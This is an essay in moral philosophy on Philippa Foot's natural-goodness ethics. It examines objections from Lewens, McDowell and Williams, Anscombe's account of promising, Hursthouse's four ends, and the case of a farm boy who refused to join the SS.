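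Lockhart and Lott imagine a sceptic who has never seen a chimpanzee and insists that chimpanzees fly by flapping their arms. When a primatologist objects, he replies that the ones she has seen are all defective. He isn't contradicting himself, but the primatologist has far better reasons for her view. In biology, as elsewhere, evidence can leave only one reasonable belief without logically guaranteeing it. Nobody can deduce from the shape of a lion's teeth that lions use them to kill prey, but anyone who has watched lions eat will believe it.

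Lockhart and Lott say that Li and colleagues also relied on an idea of a life form when they examined pigs' red blood cells for their article in *Cell*. Li and colleagues already knew roughly what the cells' protein skeleton does. It supports the membrane, and short filaments act as hubs that join its fibres. They didn't know the fine structure of these hubs, so they examined some with an electron microscope and used the images to better understand how the skeleton works. They reported some percentages, such as that one structure took one form in 40% of the particles and another in 60%, but their central claims weren't statistical.

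The technical statements in the *Cell* article have the same form as "the bobcat breeds in spring". This is good evidence against Lewens's suggestion that Foot and Thompson are describing everyday ideas of species and function that have no close connection with the technical ideas in biology journals.

### Chimpanzees that kill infants

Lewens imagines a case that is harder to settle by observation. Two naturalists disagree about whether killing newborns is characteristic of chimpanzees. One treats the killers as normal, while the other treats them as malfunctioning. Each can give a coherent account of chimpanzee life based on their view.

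Lockhart and Lott agree that this is difficult. We can easily see what eating fruit does for a chimpanzee, but it's harder to see what killing infants does. But Lockhart and Lott think this is just a gap in our knowledge, which primatologists have begun to fill. In 1999, Arcadi and Wrangham reviewed the known cases and found little pattern. Both males and females killed infants, alone or with others, and they ate only some of the victims. Some mothers spent more time with the killers afterwards, and some spent less.

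By 2020, Lowe and colleagues had 24 years of data from one chimpanzee population in Uganda's Budongo Forest, and they tested four explanations for why chimpanzees kill infants. If chimpanzees killed infants for meat, they should eat the whole body and kill males and females equally often. If they killed to reduce competition for mates, they should do neither. The best-supported explanation was that males kill infants to mate with the mothers sooner, because females don't ovulate while nursing. On this explanation, males should spare their own offspring and leave the mothers uninjured.

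Lowe and colleagues call this explanation sexual selection, which sounds like a claim about evolution. But Lockhart and Lott point out that it concerns what the killing does for a male now, which is the kind of function that matters to Foot. (They allow that thinking about evolution can suggest which functions to look for.)

The research shows that evidence can bear on such a question, but Lewens's naturalists could both accept all the evidence and still disagree. The data come from a single population in which infanticide is unusually common. One naturalist may say that the male chimpanzee kills infants to mate sooner. The other may say that these males have found an advantage in unusual conditions, as a dog may learn to open a fridge, and that this isn't how the chimpanzee lives.

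Foot's test favours the naturalist who counts the killing as characteristic, since it helps the male to reproduce. But then a male who never harms an infant seems defective by Thompson's rule, because he lacks something that plays a part in the life cycle of his kind. It would be more sensible to say that male chimpanzees reproduce in several ways and that killing infants is one of them, much as sea otters have fur of various densities. However, we can't choose between the three descriptions we now have using what Lowe and colleagues found about the effects of killing. Lockhart and Lott say that there could always be more facts. If a toxin turned out to go along with the killings, for example, that would support the view that the killers are malfunctioning. But nobody can be sure that there is always such a fact to find.

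### Life forms as projections

Lewens would let biologists keep talking about life forms. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that we must think of living things as having them. In a talk also called *Species Natures*, Lewens (2016) even complained that Thompson's critics had not given this argument enough credit. But he denies that life forms therefore exist. He calls his alternative *Kantian projectivism*. Kant held that we can think of something as an organism only by thinking of its parts as serving the whole, and on Lewens's view life forms are likewise something we bring to nature in order to study it.

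Lewens imagines an embryologist. Many eggs and sperm never combine, many embryos die early, and others survive in all sorts of configurations. She can't explain the chemistry of every outcome, so she picks out certain outcomes as the end-points of proper development and compares the rest with them. She needs these end-points for her research, but they don't cause any embryo to develop. So Lewens sees no need for facts about which end-points are the proper ones. In his view, "there are only token organisms with spectacular variability", meaning individual plants and animals that differ from one another.

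Projectivism would make the lifespan puzzle easy, because researchers could take 60 or 110 years as their benchmark, depending on what they wanted to study. But Foot would have to give up her view that the standard for an oak comes from the oak's own kind. An oak with shallow roots would be defective only by a standard that botanists had found useful.

It isn't clear what kind of view this is. Woodford (2016) distinguishes the theory that all talk of purpose in nature is mistaken from "methodological teleology", which keeps such talk as a tool for research. Lockhart and Lott classify Lewens's view as methodological teleology, but they say he leaves open whether statements about life forms are true because scientists stipulate them, false but useful, or not statements of fact at all. Lewens wonders whether Thompson might agree with him.

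Lockhart and Lott's main objection is that the story about the embryologist starts too late, when she is already looking at eggs and sperm. An egg is a part with a role in reproduction, so if Thompson is right, she can't recognise one without some idea of the life form it belongs to. In that case, she can't first observe organisms without any idea of their life forms and then project life forms onto them. Lockhart and Lott add that if we left life forms out, we would have no grounds for calling the organisms variable, since we would have no idea of them as organisms.

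Lockhart and Lott also ask what Lewens means when he says that biology can't do without these end-points. Early modern mapmakers needed ships to map the world, but only because they didn't have satellites. Lockhart and Lott think that biology needs life forms in the way that basketball needs a ball, since a game without one wouldn't be basketball. A purely chemical account of what happens in an embryo may be correct, but it doesn't identify which living process is going on.

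If Lewens accepts Thompson's argument, he can't say that there are organisms but no life forms, at least not in the way he does. But this objection depends on Thompson's premise that we can recognise a vital process only by thinking of a kind of creature. A reader may doubt that premise, and even if it's true, it doesn't follow that life forms exist. Lockhart and Lott admit that a bolder projectivist could say that individual zebras are projections too, along with their kidneys and the whole distinction between living and non-living things. They think perhaps nothing in Foot or Thompson rules this out. They reply only that the burden of proof is on anyone who says it, because the difference between a plant and a rock doesn't look like a convention.

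A projectivist could also take the more modest view that organisms are real and that we can't describe them without some idea of their life form, but that sometimes more than one idea would do equally well. Similarly, we can't say how fast a train is moving without measuring its speed relative to something, such as the ground or the sun. No choice is uniquely correct, yet trains really do move. The objection about the embryologist doesn't affect this view, which holds that she has a life form in mind from the beginning.

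This modest view doesn't change how we describe the zebra's kidneys, because no rival description would do equally well. It matters in cases like the Budongo chimpanzees, where whether an animal counts as defective may depend on which description we choose. Such cases are probably rare enough among oaks and owls for Foot's purposes. Scott Woodcock has argued that there are many among humans. Lockhart and Lott leave this objection aside because they are defending only the general account of living things.

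## How do virtues and vices become facts about human beings?

Foot moves gradually from evaluating roots and kidneys to evaluating character. *Furthering Philippa Foot* includes a passage from *Natural Goodness* in which she says that we don't need to dive like gannets or see in the dark like owls, but we do need enough memory and concentration to learn a language, and eyes that can recognise a face at a glance. She adds that human parents, like lionesses, are defective if they don't teach their young the skills needed to survive.

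With the example of parents, Foot moves from evaluating what a creature has to evaluating what it does. Nobody needs a moral theory to see that something is wrong with a lioness that leaves her cubs unable to hunt. Foot says she is "quite seriously" likening the basis of moral evaluation to that of evaluating animal behaviour (quoted in Allodi, 2019, *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the analogy between moral judgments and the evaluation of other living beings*).

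### A defect in the will

Suppose two fathers fail to teach their children to cross a road safely, one because he has a severe memory disorder and the other because he can't be bothered. Both fall short of how human beings bring up their young, but only the second is a bad father in the moral sense. Schwartz (2017) explains in *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation* that Foot takes moral judgments to be about goodness of the will, not of sight, dexterity or memory.

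We can assess the will, in this sense, much as we assess eyesight. An animal with good eyes sees what it needs to see. A person with a good will recognises the considerations that count, such as the fact that she made a promise or that her neighbour needs help, and acts on them. Foot describes the virtues in this way. A charitable person treats a neighbour's need as a strong reason to help, while someone without charity either misses the reason or doesn't act on it.

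Not every defect of will is a moral one. Foot imagines a burglar who sits down to watch television in the house he is robbing and gets caught. He has been dishonest and he has also been a fool, and we can criticise him for his foolishness without implying that a more careful burglary would have been fine. Foot thinks that both criticisms are about how well he responds to reasons. (Whether an honest life really is something that he has reason to choose is a separate problem.)

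Lionesses don't respond to reasons in this way, and Foot admits that the difference brings a "sea change" in how we evaluate human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that other animals go for a good thing that they see, whereas human beings go for what they see *as* good. A hungry dog eats the food on the table, but a hungry woman may leave it there because it belongs to someone else or because she is fasting. To judge what she did, we have to judge her view of what was worth doing, and people find many things worth doing besides surviving and having children.

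According to Foot, we evaluate human beings by the same pattern of judgment that we use for oaks. But a critic could accept the pattern and doubt that any statement about justice or charity can play the role that "oaks have deep roots" plays in judging an oak. Foot's best answer is Anscombe's argument about promising.

### Why people need promises

Anscombe (1969), in *On Promising and its Justice, and Whether it Needs be Respected in Foro Interno*, asks what ways there are of getting human beings to do things. In an example from David Hume that fits her question, my neighbour's corn is ripe today, mine will be ripe tomorrow, and each of us needs the other's help with the harvest. If I help him today, how can I get him to help me tomorrow?

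Suppose I need a man's help. I could order him to give it if I had authority over him, but few people have authority over everyone whose help they need. I could threaten or pay him, but few people have the power to hurt or help others without damage to themselves. He might help because he is fond of me, but few of us inspire so much affection that we can rely on it for everything. If he can give me his word, I can rely on that. Anscombe says that human life requires people to get one another to do things "far beyond what could be secured by those other means."

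She means that human beings need promises to gain some good or escape some evil, not that they would die out without them. Nieswandt (2016), in *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity*, traces this sense of necessity to Aristotle, though it was Foot who named it "Aristotelian necessity". Thomas Aquinas explained it with two examples, which Vogler (2020), in *Aristotelian Necessity*, quotes in a note. A sick man needs medicine to get rid of his illness, even if he could stay alive without it, and someone whose money is in Aegina needs to sail there to collect it. Promising is necessary in the same way, because without it we couldn't count on people whom we can't command, frighten or charm.

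It is harder to explain how giving one's word can bind anybody. Anscombe shows this with an invented word. Suppose that my neighbour says he will come tomorrow and adds "I blip it". We might say that blipping makes it an offence for him not to come, but if we ask what the offence is, the answer is that he will have gone against a blip, which is circular. Saying that he will have wronged me doesn't help, because the only wrong we can name is breaking a promise. It would be easy to see how he was bound if he were wired to a device that paralysed him whenever he tried to stay at home, but a promise has no such mechanism.

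Anscombe's solution, which she credits to Hume, is that promises bind only within a practice. Nothing about a small piece of wood obliges me to move it, but if it is my king in a game of chess and it's in check, I have to. Children learn what "you have to" means in a game by playing games, not by first learning what a rule is and then applying the idea to chess. Similarly, they learn what a promise is by growing up among people who make promises and complain when others break them.

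People should have a practice of promising because human life needs it, but my neighbour must come tomorrow because he promised. Nieswandt argues that Anscombe keeps these two reasons apart. The good that promising does is a background condition without which promises wouldn't bind anyone, but it isn't the reason for keeping a particular promise. Similarly, we might defend private property by saying what it does for people, but if someone asks why this theatre seat is yours, the answer is that you bought the ticket.

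This makes it less obvious how Foot can conclude that a particular promise-breaker is defective. *John Hare's God's Command, 4.4.3, "The Good Promise-Keeper"*, from Moral Apologetics, recounts an example she uses to address the difficulty. An anthropologist has promised a man in Malaya never to photograph him. Later he could take a valuable picture without anyone finding out. It would do no harm, and the practice of promising would certainly survive. Foot still thinks taking the picture would be defective. She says that someone who makes a promise uses a special tool that people invented for the better conduct of their lives. The obligation isn't absolute, but it doesn't disappear just because breaking the promise would be harmless.

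Her verdict makes sense if we remember what the tool is for. People need promises precisely where authority, force and affection run out. A man who keeps his word only when he might get caught, or when he would upset a friend, gives others nothing that they couldn't have got from his fear or his affection. The whole argument then goes like this:

1. Human beings need to count on one another well beyond what authority, force and affection can secure.
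2. To do this, they need a practice of giving their word.
3. The practice meets the need only if people treat having given their word as a reason to act, even when they have no other motive.
4. So treating one's word as a reason plays a part in human life, as deep roots do in the life of an oak.
5. This man doesn't treat his word as a reason.
6. So this man is defective in his will.

One objection to the second step is that courts can enforce agreements. But courts use force, which can cover only a small share of what people arrange with one another, and they depend on witnesses and officials who keep their oaths. Nieswandt suggests that such necessities come in degrees, since we may need some practices only because of the other practices we have. A society with very different institutions might need less promising than ours does, though it's hard to imagine one that needed none.

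The third step looks weaker. Promising survives although many people break promises, so human life seems to need only that *enough* people keep them. Foot can answer that forests also survive although many oaks have shallow roots. Her argument depends on how human beings meet the need that promising serves, and they meet it by keeping their word. She never claimed that the kind would perish if one member fell short.

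Thompson suggests that a faithful person's disposition to keep promises is the practice of promising, present in that person, so that what is good in the practice carries over to the act. Nieswandt thinks that Anscombe would reject this, partly because practices, unlike life forms, can be better or worse. Foot doesn't seem to need so close a connection between person and practice, because her claim is about the disposition, and the third step already explains why the practice requires it.

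Deng (2024), in *Anscombe on Promising and Human Linguistic Practice*, also argues that promises can both depend on convention and be something human beings need. The convention can vary from place to place, whether it is a handshake, an oath or a signature, while the need stays the same.

Promising may be an unusually favourable case for this argument, because we can state its purpose. Vogler points out that Anscombe herself later insisted that crucial aspects of ethics could not be understood in terms of what human life needs. So the argument gives us good reason to regard faithlessness as a natural defect, but it would be rash to assume that a similar argument will work for every other vice.

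### Stings and free riders

The anthropologist would have gained by breaking his promise, but on Geach's view a trait can be a defect even when it does its owner no harm. Levy recalls Geach's remark that people need virtues as bees need stings. A honey bee that stings a person usually dies, so the sting does nothing for that bee. But bees defend their nests by stinging, and a worker without a sting is defective. In the same way, people need courage and justice even though some may die because they are brave or just.

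The sting doesn't have to help the nest every time either. In a passage Lott quotes, Foot remarks that a bee may act properly in stinging a gardener even if this brings about the destruction of the nest. We judge the bee by the part stinging plays in the life of bees, rather than by the result of a particular sting.

Foot's example is a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt. This wolf may be better fed and less bruised than the others, but Foot still considers it defective because wolves hunt in packs. As Levy says, such a defect need not make its owner suffer.

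Clewell (2011), in *The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, explains Foot's step from bees to people by saying that if I know I depend on others to flourish, it would be irrational to ignore them, so I should tell the truth and keep my promises. This reasoning works for someone whose neighbours will stop helping him if he lets them down, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the anthropologist, who would lose nothing by breaking his promise. Foot's example of the wolf is a better guide to her view, because she can call the wolf defective without showing that its laziness will harm it.

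The philosopher John Hare doubts that the lazy wolf is clearly defective. The Moral Apologetics piece *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2, "Good Roots and Good Wolves"* connects his doubt with Foot's distinction between natural goodness and mere usefulness, such as a horse's usefulness to its rider. Perhaps the wolf is only a nuisance to the other wolves. But the pack isn't related to the wolf as a rider is to a horse. Wolves get their food by hunting together, including the food this one eats, so to describe what it fails to do is to describe how wolves live.

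Lott points out that his example of fighting elk is a harder case for Foot. A bull that lives well as an elk does so partly by keeping other bulls from mating. Lott asks whether human beings might be like that, with some people able to live well only by preventing others from doing so. He is confident that they aren't, and that Foot would agree, but he admits that nothing in her general account of natural goodness guarantees it. The examples of the bee and the wolf show that a defect can harm only others. To show that human beings resemble wolves more than elk in this respect, we need facts about human beings, such as the fact that we can't get what we need from one another by fighting.

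### Hursthouse's four ends

Foot argues for one virtue at a time, while Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* offers a general scheme for testing any character trait proposed as a virtue. She starts with plants, which we evaluate by how well their parts and operations serve two ends, the survival of the individual and the continuance of the species. Many animals also act, have desires and emotions, and feel enjoyment and pain, so for them she adds a third end, the enjoyment and freedom from pain characteristic of their kind. For social animals she adds a fourth, the good functioning of the group.

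The word "characteristic" is important in the third end. It is no defect in a wolf to feel pain when it treads on a thorn, since a wolf that couldn't would soon be lame. But a wolf whose badly formed hip hurts at every step lacks a freedom from pain that wolves characteristically have. Applied to a wolf, the whole scheme looks something like this:

| What we evaluate | In a good wolf | What it serves |
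|---|---|---|
| Parts | Strong jaws, sound legs | Survival |
| Operations | Digesting meat, producing milk | Survival, continuance of the species |
| Actions | Hunting with the pack, feeding pups | Survival, continuance of the species, the functioning of the pack |
| Emotions and desires | Fear of real dangers, attachment to the pack | Survival, enjoyment, the functioning of the pack |

Foot's free-riding wolf may have excellent jaws and digestion and fail only in its actions, and perhaps its desires. Another wolf may hunt loyally on a bad leg. We can't always use the scheme to decide which is the better wolf, and Hursthouse doesn't expect us to. Allodi quotes her view that such evaluations are objective, and even scientific, but hold only "for the most part" and are quite imprecise.

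Ethical evaluation of people concerns their actions, emotions, desires and reasoning, not physical traits such as digestion. A courageous person, for example, feels fear when there is something to fear but can still do what needs doing. This helps her survive dangers that someone who panicked would not, and it helps her protect her children, which helps the species continue. A group also needs courageous members to defend it and to speak up so that it can correct its mistakes. And courage lets people enjoy things that involve risk, such as travel and falling in love.

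Charity fits the scheme in a different way because, like the bee's sting, it is evaluated partly by what it does for others. It does little for the charitable person's own survival, and may shorten her life if she nurses people with an infectious disease. But every human being begins life helpless, and most become helpless again through illness or age. Somebody has to look after them, often with no prospect of repayment. Charity therefore serves other people's survival and freedom from pain, and a group functions better when its members can expect such help.

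Hare's second objection is that the four ends don't explain why some dispositions to pursue them are good and others aren't. A gangster's ruthless loyalty may keep him alive, provide for his children, bring him a lot of enjoyment and make the gang run smoothly. Hursthouse could reply that the gang isn't the relevant group, and that it ruins life for the town around it. That seems right, but the same problem arises with a prosperous town that lives by plundering its neighbours. To rule that out, we have to say which people count as members of the group, and "the good functioning of the social group" doesn't settle that by itself.

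The scheme does exclude some things, however. Hursthouse considers the proposal that a really good person would care equally about everyone, with no special attachment to her own children or friends. Human children need years of care, and they generally get it from people who are especially attached to them. Someone who thinks complete impartiality is a virtue therefore has to explain how children would grow up, and how groups would hold together, if people had this trait. Hursthouse doesn't claim to have proved that nobody could explain this.

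### A rational way of living

Hursthouse then makes a concession at least as large as Foot's. Other animals live as they do because it is in their nature, and unlike human beings, they can't think of an alternative and decide to try it. Human beings live in monasteries and on fishing boats, and bring up children in couples, large households and communes. If we tried to write a natural history of the human being with entries like those for the wolf, we could write only a few.

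She concludes that the characteristic human way of living is a *rational* one, by which she means any way that we can rightly see as good and as something we have reason to do. This isn't a claim about how most people live. Many of us do much that we can't rightly see as good, just as most monarch larvae never become butterflies.

But this seems to make the four ends unnecessary for deciding whether a trait is a virtue. Under the scheme, charity is a virtue if it serves the four ends in the way characteristic of human beings, which is whatever way we have reason to follow. So we must first know whether we have reason to be charitable, and once we know that, we already know whether charity is a virtue.

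Julia Annas, who is sympathetic to much of Hursthouse's project, distinguishes two relations that our reason might have to our biological ends, as Allodi explains. On what Annas calls the weaker relation, we use reason to decide how to pursue the four ends, but not whether to pursue them. Biology then keeps its authority, but it may support conclusions that Hursthouse would reject, such as that women should arrange their lives around childbearing. On the stronger relation, which Annas prefers, we can also use reason to question the ends themselves. Facts about our biology are then only part of "the material that rationality has to work on", and the comparison with wolves loses most of its importance for ethics.

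Hursthouse says that the ends really do "constrain, substantially," what she can reasonably call a virtue. The example of impartiality suggests that she is at least partly right. Complete impartiality would not be a virtue in creatures like us if it left our children with no one to bring them up, however rational it might look to a philosopher. But the ends can rule out a way of living without picking out the one we should follow. For instance, they count against any way of life in which children go uncared for, but they don't determine whether couples or communes should do the caring.

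This role is more modest than the one the ends have for wolves, and it works better for traits than for single choices. A trait that would make it impossible for people to raise children is a poor candidate for a virtue. It doesn't follow that each person should have children, and neither Hursthouse nor Foot thinks so. If Hursthouse evaluates only traits, she can avoid the worst of the conclusions that worry Annas. But she then needs ethical judgment to decide when an individual may set one of the ends aside, and the scheme can't supply it.

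Allodi notes that Hursthouse denies deriving ethics from an ethically neutral biology. She compares the work to repairing a ship at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. We replace one plank at a time while standing on the others, and some of those planks are ethical beliefs. John Hacker-Wright goes further and reads the four ends as part of how we understand ourselves as rational beings, rather than as findings about our biology. If he is right, Annas's objection doesn't apply, but the ends also no longer provide an independent check on our ethical beliefs.

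In an interview, Philosophy Experiments' *The Natural*, Foot explains natural goodness as "What any living thing needs for its particular life". She thinks that human beings need much more than survival and offspring, including friendships, family ties and rules to live by. Levy notes that she takes these needs to call for virtues such as loyalty and fairness. Because Foot has no list of human ends, she doesn't have to explain why there should be exactly four, but she does have to show in each case that the need is real and that the virtue meets it.

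The charge of emptiness applies to her too. If good human action is just action on good reasons, we still don't know which reasons are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Foot would answer by making practical reason relative to the species. Someone who reasons without regard to what human beings need is reasoning badly *for a human being*, however clever he may be. On this reading, human needs help determine what counts as thinking well about what to do, though they don't dictate our actions as instinct dictates a wolf's.

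This answer is only as good as our knowledge of what people need. It works for promising because people who disagree about almost everything still need to rely on one another. Even Callicles needs allies who keep their word. He may say that *he* needn't keep his, since Anscombe claimed only that *few* people can get what they want by force, and he is one of the few. Foot could reply that he is like the slow deer in the zoo, which is defective even though it has nothing to run from, but Callicles might agree that he is defective in that sense and not mind.

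## Why should anyone care about being a good human being?

If Callicles can agree that he is defective and not mind, then calling something defective doesn't by itself give anybody a reason to change it. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*, illustrate the worry with land mines. We can say without contradiction that all the mines in a field are defective and that this is how they should be. Similarly, a woman could accept every fact about the human form, admit that she falls short of it, and ask why that should matter to her. She might know that children are born helpless and still not see why she ought to help them. As Philosophy Experiments points out, we could blame her for this without finding a mistake in her logic.

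### A wolf that can reason

John McDowell gave this objection its best-known form in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), written for a volume in Foot's honour. He imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Until then it hunted with the pack because that is what wolves do. Now it can think of alternatives, such as living like Foot's free-riding wolf, and ask why it should still hunt with the pack.

Wolves need to hunt together, but McDowell argues that nothing follows from this about what a particular wolf needs. Similarly, human beings have 32 teeth, and I am a human being, but I may have only 29. Natural-historical judgments can be true despite exceptions, so an individual can accept one and regard herself as an exception. We could add that this wolf will go hungry if the pack throws it out, but then we would be appealing to its own interests and not to the nature of wolves. McDowell concludes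 that once an animal can reason, the nature of its species "abdicates from a previously unquestionable authority" over what it does.

McDowell was writing six years before *Natural Goodness*, but Hendley (2009), in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, says that McDowell's target is basically the position Foot published there. Philosophers disagree about how far apart McDowell and Foot are. Clewell takes McDowell to be rejecting any attempt to base ethics on scientific facts that lie outside our ethical outlook. Settegast's review *John Hacker-Wright (ed.): Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue* (2019) reports that Hursthouse thinks McDowell was trying to help Foot say what she meant. Hendley thinks McDowell's objections show what we can defensibly take from Foot but don't give us grounds to reject her.

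### The farm boy from the Sudetenland

Foot thought about a human version of the wolf's question from the 1950s on, and she gave three different answers to it. The best test of them is a case from her last published article, *Rationality and Goodness* (2004). On 3 February 1944, a young man known only as "A Farm Boy from the Sudetenland" wrote to his parents that he and a friend had been condemned to death for refusing to join the SS. He knew what the SS had to do, and he said they would both rather die than "stain our consciences with such deeds of horror".

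Foot asks whether this was a rational choice, since joining would at least have saved his life. She calls his situation a "tight corner" because both desire and self-interest seem to favour doing wrong.

In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), Foot argued that everyone has reason to be virtuous because virtue is in everyone's interest. She compared vice to an injury. We need our hands for almost anything we might want to do, so we all have reason to avoid injuring them. An injury may occasionally bring an advantage, but no sensible person would choose it if she could get the advantage another way. Foot thought we need virtues just as much, because other people can help or obstruct nearly everything we try to do.

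The obvious objection is that acting justly sometimes does a person more harm than good. Foot answered that we should ask whether being a just person benefits us, not whether each just act does. On this view, the farm boy had a trait worth having, and it led to his death, much as the deer's speed took it into the trap. But unlike the deer, which can't decide to be slow for a day, the boy could have signed. If he was just out of self-interest, it's hard to see why self-interest wasn't also a reason to make an exception when his life was at stake.

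Foot later said that her early view had failed in the case of justice, because a just person must be ready to act against her own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot* repeats Gavin Lawrence's point that she had already taken account of this in 1959, when she defended justice as a general disposition. She never explained what was wrong with that defence.

By 1972, in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives", Foot had given up the claim that everyone has reason to be moral. She compared morality with etiquette. "Don't make personal remarks" applies even to someone who doesn't care about manners, since he is rude if he makes them. But if he doesn't mind being rude, he may have no reason to stop. Foot argued that the same is true of someone who rejects morality, and that we can convict him "of villainy but not of inconsistency". On this view,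 the farm boy had a reason to refuse because he cared about what the SS did to people. A neighbour who didn't care and joined would have been wicked but not irrational.

Critics thought that this left morality defenceless. Foot thought that they underestimated people, who may simply care about the suffering of others and want everyone to be treated with respect. But her position was odd because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, she still believed that self-interest gives people reasons whatever they want. A young man who doesn't care what happens to him at sixty would then have a reason to look after his lungs, while one who doesn't care about the victims of the SS would have no reason not to join it. If self-interest can give people reasons that don't depend on their desires, it isn't clear why morality can't.

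### Quinn's reversal

Foot wrote in 2004 that she had struggled with this problem unsuccessfully all her philosophical life. She thought she could do better because of two papers by her late friend Warren Quinn, to whom she had dedicated *Natural Goodness*. Quinn's argument, as she presents it, goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that practical rationality is only a matter of satisfying one's desires, or of securing one's own well-being, with no moral limits on what these can include.
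2. Then it could be rational to do something disgraceful, and even irrational not to.
3. But we think of practical rationality as a kind of master virtue, which has the last word on what to do.
4. It would not deserve that status if it could tell us to do something disgraceful.
5. So practical rationality must be something else.

Before Quinn, philosophers usually started with a theory of rationality and then tried to show that just actions satisfy it. Quinn starts with the judgment that an action such as joining the SS would be shameful, and rejects any theory on which that action might be the rational thing to do.

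Foot thinks neither of the usual theories can explain why the farm boy's choice was rational. Someone might say that he was satisfying his strongest desire, since he wrote that he would rather die. But he presumably still wanted to live and was afraid of hanging, and if choosing something were enough to show that we wanted it most, every choice would be rational. Someone else might say that remorse would have ruined the rest of his life. Foot agrees that remorse is a real harm, but she calls this argument special pleading, because it assumes in advance that wrongdoing will always harm the wrongdoer enough to outweigh what he gains.

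In *Natural Goodness*, Foot argues that we already reason in Quinn's way about prudence. If a woman risks her whole future for a trivial pleasure, we call her foolish even if she doesn't care about her future. This criticism conflicts with the theory that all reasons come from present desires, and we conclude that the theory is wrong rather than withdraw the criticism. Foot thus came to treat the oddity in her 1972 position as a reason to give it up.

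On Foot's final view, promises and other people's needs give us reasons to act, but so do our own interests and desires, friendship, and family, and moral considerations don't always outweigh the rest. A soldier captured by the enemy may lie to save himself, and an unexpected chance to do something one has wanted to do for years may justify breaking a trivial promise. Quinn's argument applies only when an action would be shameful, all things considered.

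An instrumentalist, who thinks rationality is only about pursuing one's ends effectively, could reject the third step. He could say that rationality is a useful skill, like being good at chess, and that the farm boy was admirable but irrational. This view is consistent, but if rationality is only a skill, calling the boy irrational no longer implies that he should have chosen differently.

A harder problem is that the argument relies on our knowing which actions are shameful. A gangster raised to believe that nothing is more disgraceful than talking to the police could argue in the same way that a theory must be wrong if it implies that informing on a murderer is rational. Foot therefore needs to show that she is right about the SS and that the gangster is wrong about the police. She looks for a way to do this in facts about what human beings need.

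### Human nature and human reasoning

This brings back McDowell's worry about the authority of nature, but Lott proposes that human nature governs how we reason rather than directly governing what we do. While the natural history of the wolf includes hunting with the pack, that of the human being would include treating certain facts as reasons, such as the fact that a friend is ill or that one has given one's word.

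Suppose a woman visits a friend in hospital because he is lonely. She doesn't reason that human beings visit the sick, that she is a human being, and that she should therefore go. If she has also promised to collect her daughter from school, she has to decide which matters more today, and she can't find the answer in a description of the species. In *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form* (2012), Lott says that our knowledge of goodness in action belongs to the practically wise person, not to the scientist.

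If Lott is right, nobody needs to aim to be a good human being. Foot makes the same point in a passage that Hlobil and Nieswandt quote. She says we should ask whether we have reason to aim at the things a good human being must aim at, such as "good rather than harm to others, or keeping faith". The woman at the hospital needs to care about her friend, and she may never have thought about the human form.

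Lott's proposal also limits what the example of the wolf can show. McDowell contrasts what the wolf can now think with what wolves did before any of them could think. But "wolves hunt in packs" describes the life of animals that act on instinct. The natural history of a kind of wolf that reasoned would have to include how it reasons and what such wolves need from one another, and we don't know what that would be. So the example shows that instinct has no authority over a creature that can question it, but not that such a creature could reason well or badly without a standard that belongs to its kind.

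However, a critic can still ask why anyone should care about the new standard. Lott himself states the challenge: if evolution produced our nature, why should that nature have any authority over us once we start asking for reasons?

### Has Foot answered the sceptic?

Hlobil and Nieswandt argue that she has. They distinguish a reason for doing something from the explanation of why it is a reason, much as Anscombe did with promises, and they apply the distinction to reasons of every kind. Facts about the human form belong only to the explanation. If I agree that my promise to help you move house is a conclusive reason to come on Saturday, and then ask why I should come, it isn't clear what I am asking for.

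They compare this with a story by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts an argument's premises but refuses to accept the conclusion until Achilles adds another premise saying that the conclusion follows. When Achilles adds it, the tortoise asks for another, and this can go on forever. Somebody who wants a further reason to act on what she already admits is a conclusive reason is like the tortoise. Foot says she is asking for a reason "where reasons must *a priori* have come to an end".

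When McDowell's wolf steps back from the hunt, it is asking either for a further reason to hunt or for evidence that the needs of the pack really are a reason. If it wants a further reason, it will need another one after that. If it wants evidence, Hlobil and Nieswandt see nothing to stop a philosopher from supplying it from facts about a life form. People can act well without knowing what makes their reasons good, just as they can reason well in mathematics without being able to prove that their methods are valid.

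Foot's own example of duelling might seem to support McDowell, because a man can ask why anyone should follow the rules of duelling, even though they may say that he should fire back when his opponent has fired. Hlobil and Nieswandt answer that he can still reason about what to do after giving up duelling, but he can't give up practical reasoning and then use it to decide whether that was wise.

Kantian critics also object that the standards of reason can't depend on an accident of evolution. Hlobil and Nieswandt accept that a slightly different species might have evolved, with different standards of good reasoning. But they say that no human being is human by accident, so the human standard necessarily applies to each of us. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks that a real moral reason must hold for every rational being, whatever its species.

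The philosopher Anselm Müller thinks that Foot may not refute the sceptic, because there are several kinds of sceptic. As Settegast explains, one doubts that human needs can account for every moral requirement, such as the absolute prohibition on murder. Another doubts that we could ever prove that human beings need a particular requirement, because their lives are so complicated and varied. Müller's practical sceptic may agree with Foot on both points. Like a smoker who agrees with his doctor but keeps smoking, he lacks the commitment to be just, and he complains that Foot has given him only evidence that he ought to be.

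Müller turns to Aquinas, who held that people have a natural disposition to recognise basic moral requirements in practice, without proof. Müller thinks this disposition develops as people grow up. If so, the practical sceptic's problem is not that he lacks an argument.

Foot admits that her arguments may not "touch his desires" if someone doesn't care about being good, but she denies that this counts against her. She seems right, since a smoker who ignores his doctor doesn't show that the doctor was mistaken, and people who knowingly act irrationally don't refute a theory of rationality.

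Bernard Williams's account of reasons gives the sceptic a better argument. As Cadilha explains, Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if he could discover that reason by deliberating from the motivations he already has. This deliberation can involve much more than finding means to ends, but Callicles might deliberate carefully from his own motivations and still never find a reason to be fair. Foot would say that he has one anyway, because a human being who reasoned well would see it. Callicles could reply that he reasons well if he gets what he wants, and ask why he should prefer Foot's definition of reasoning well to his own.

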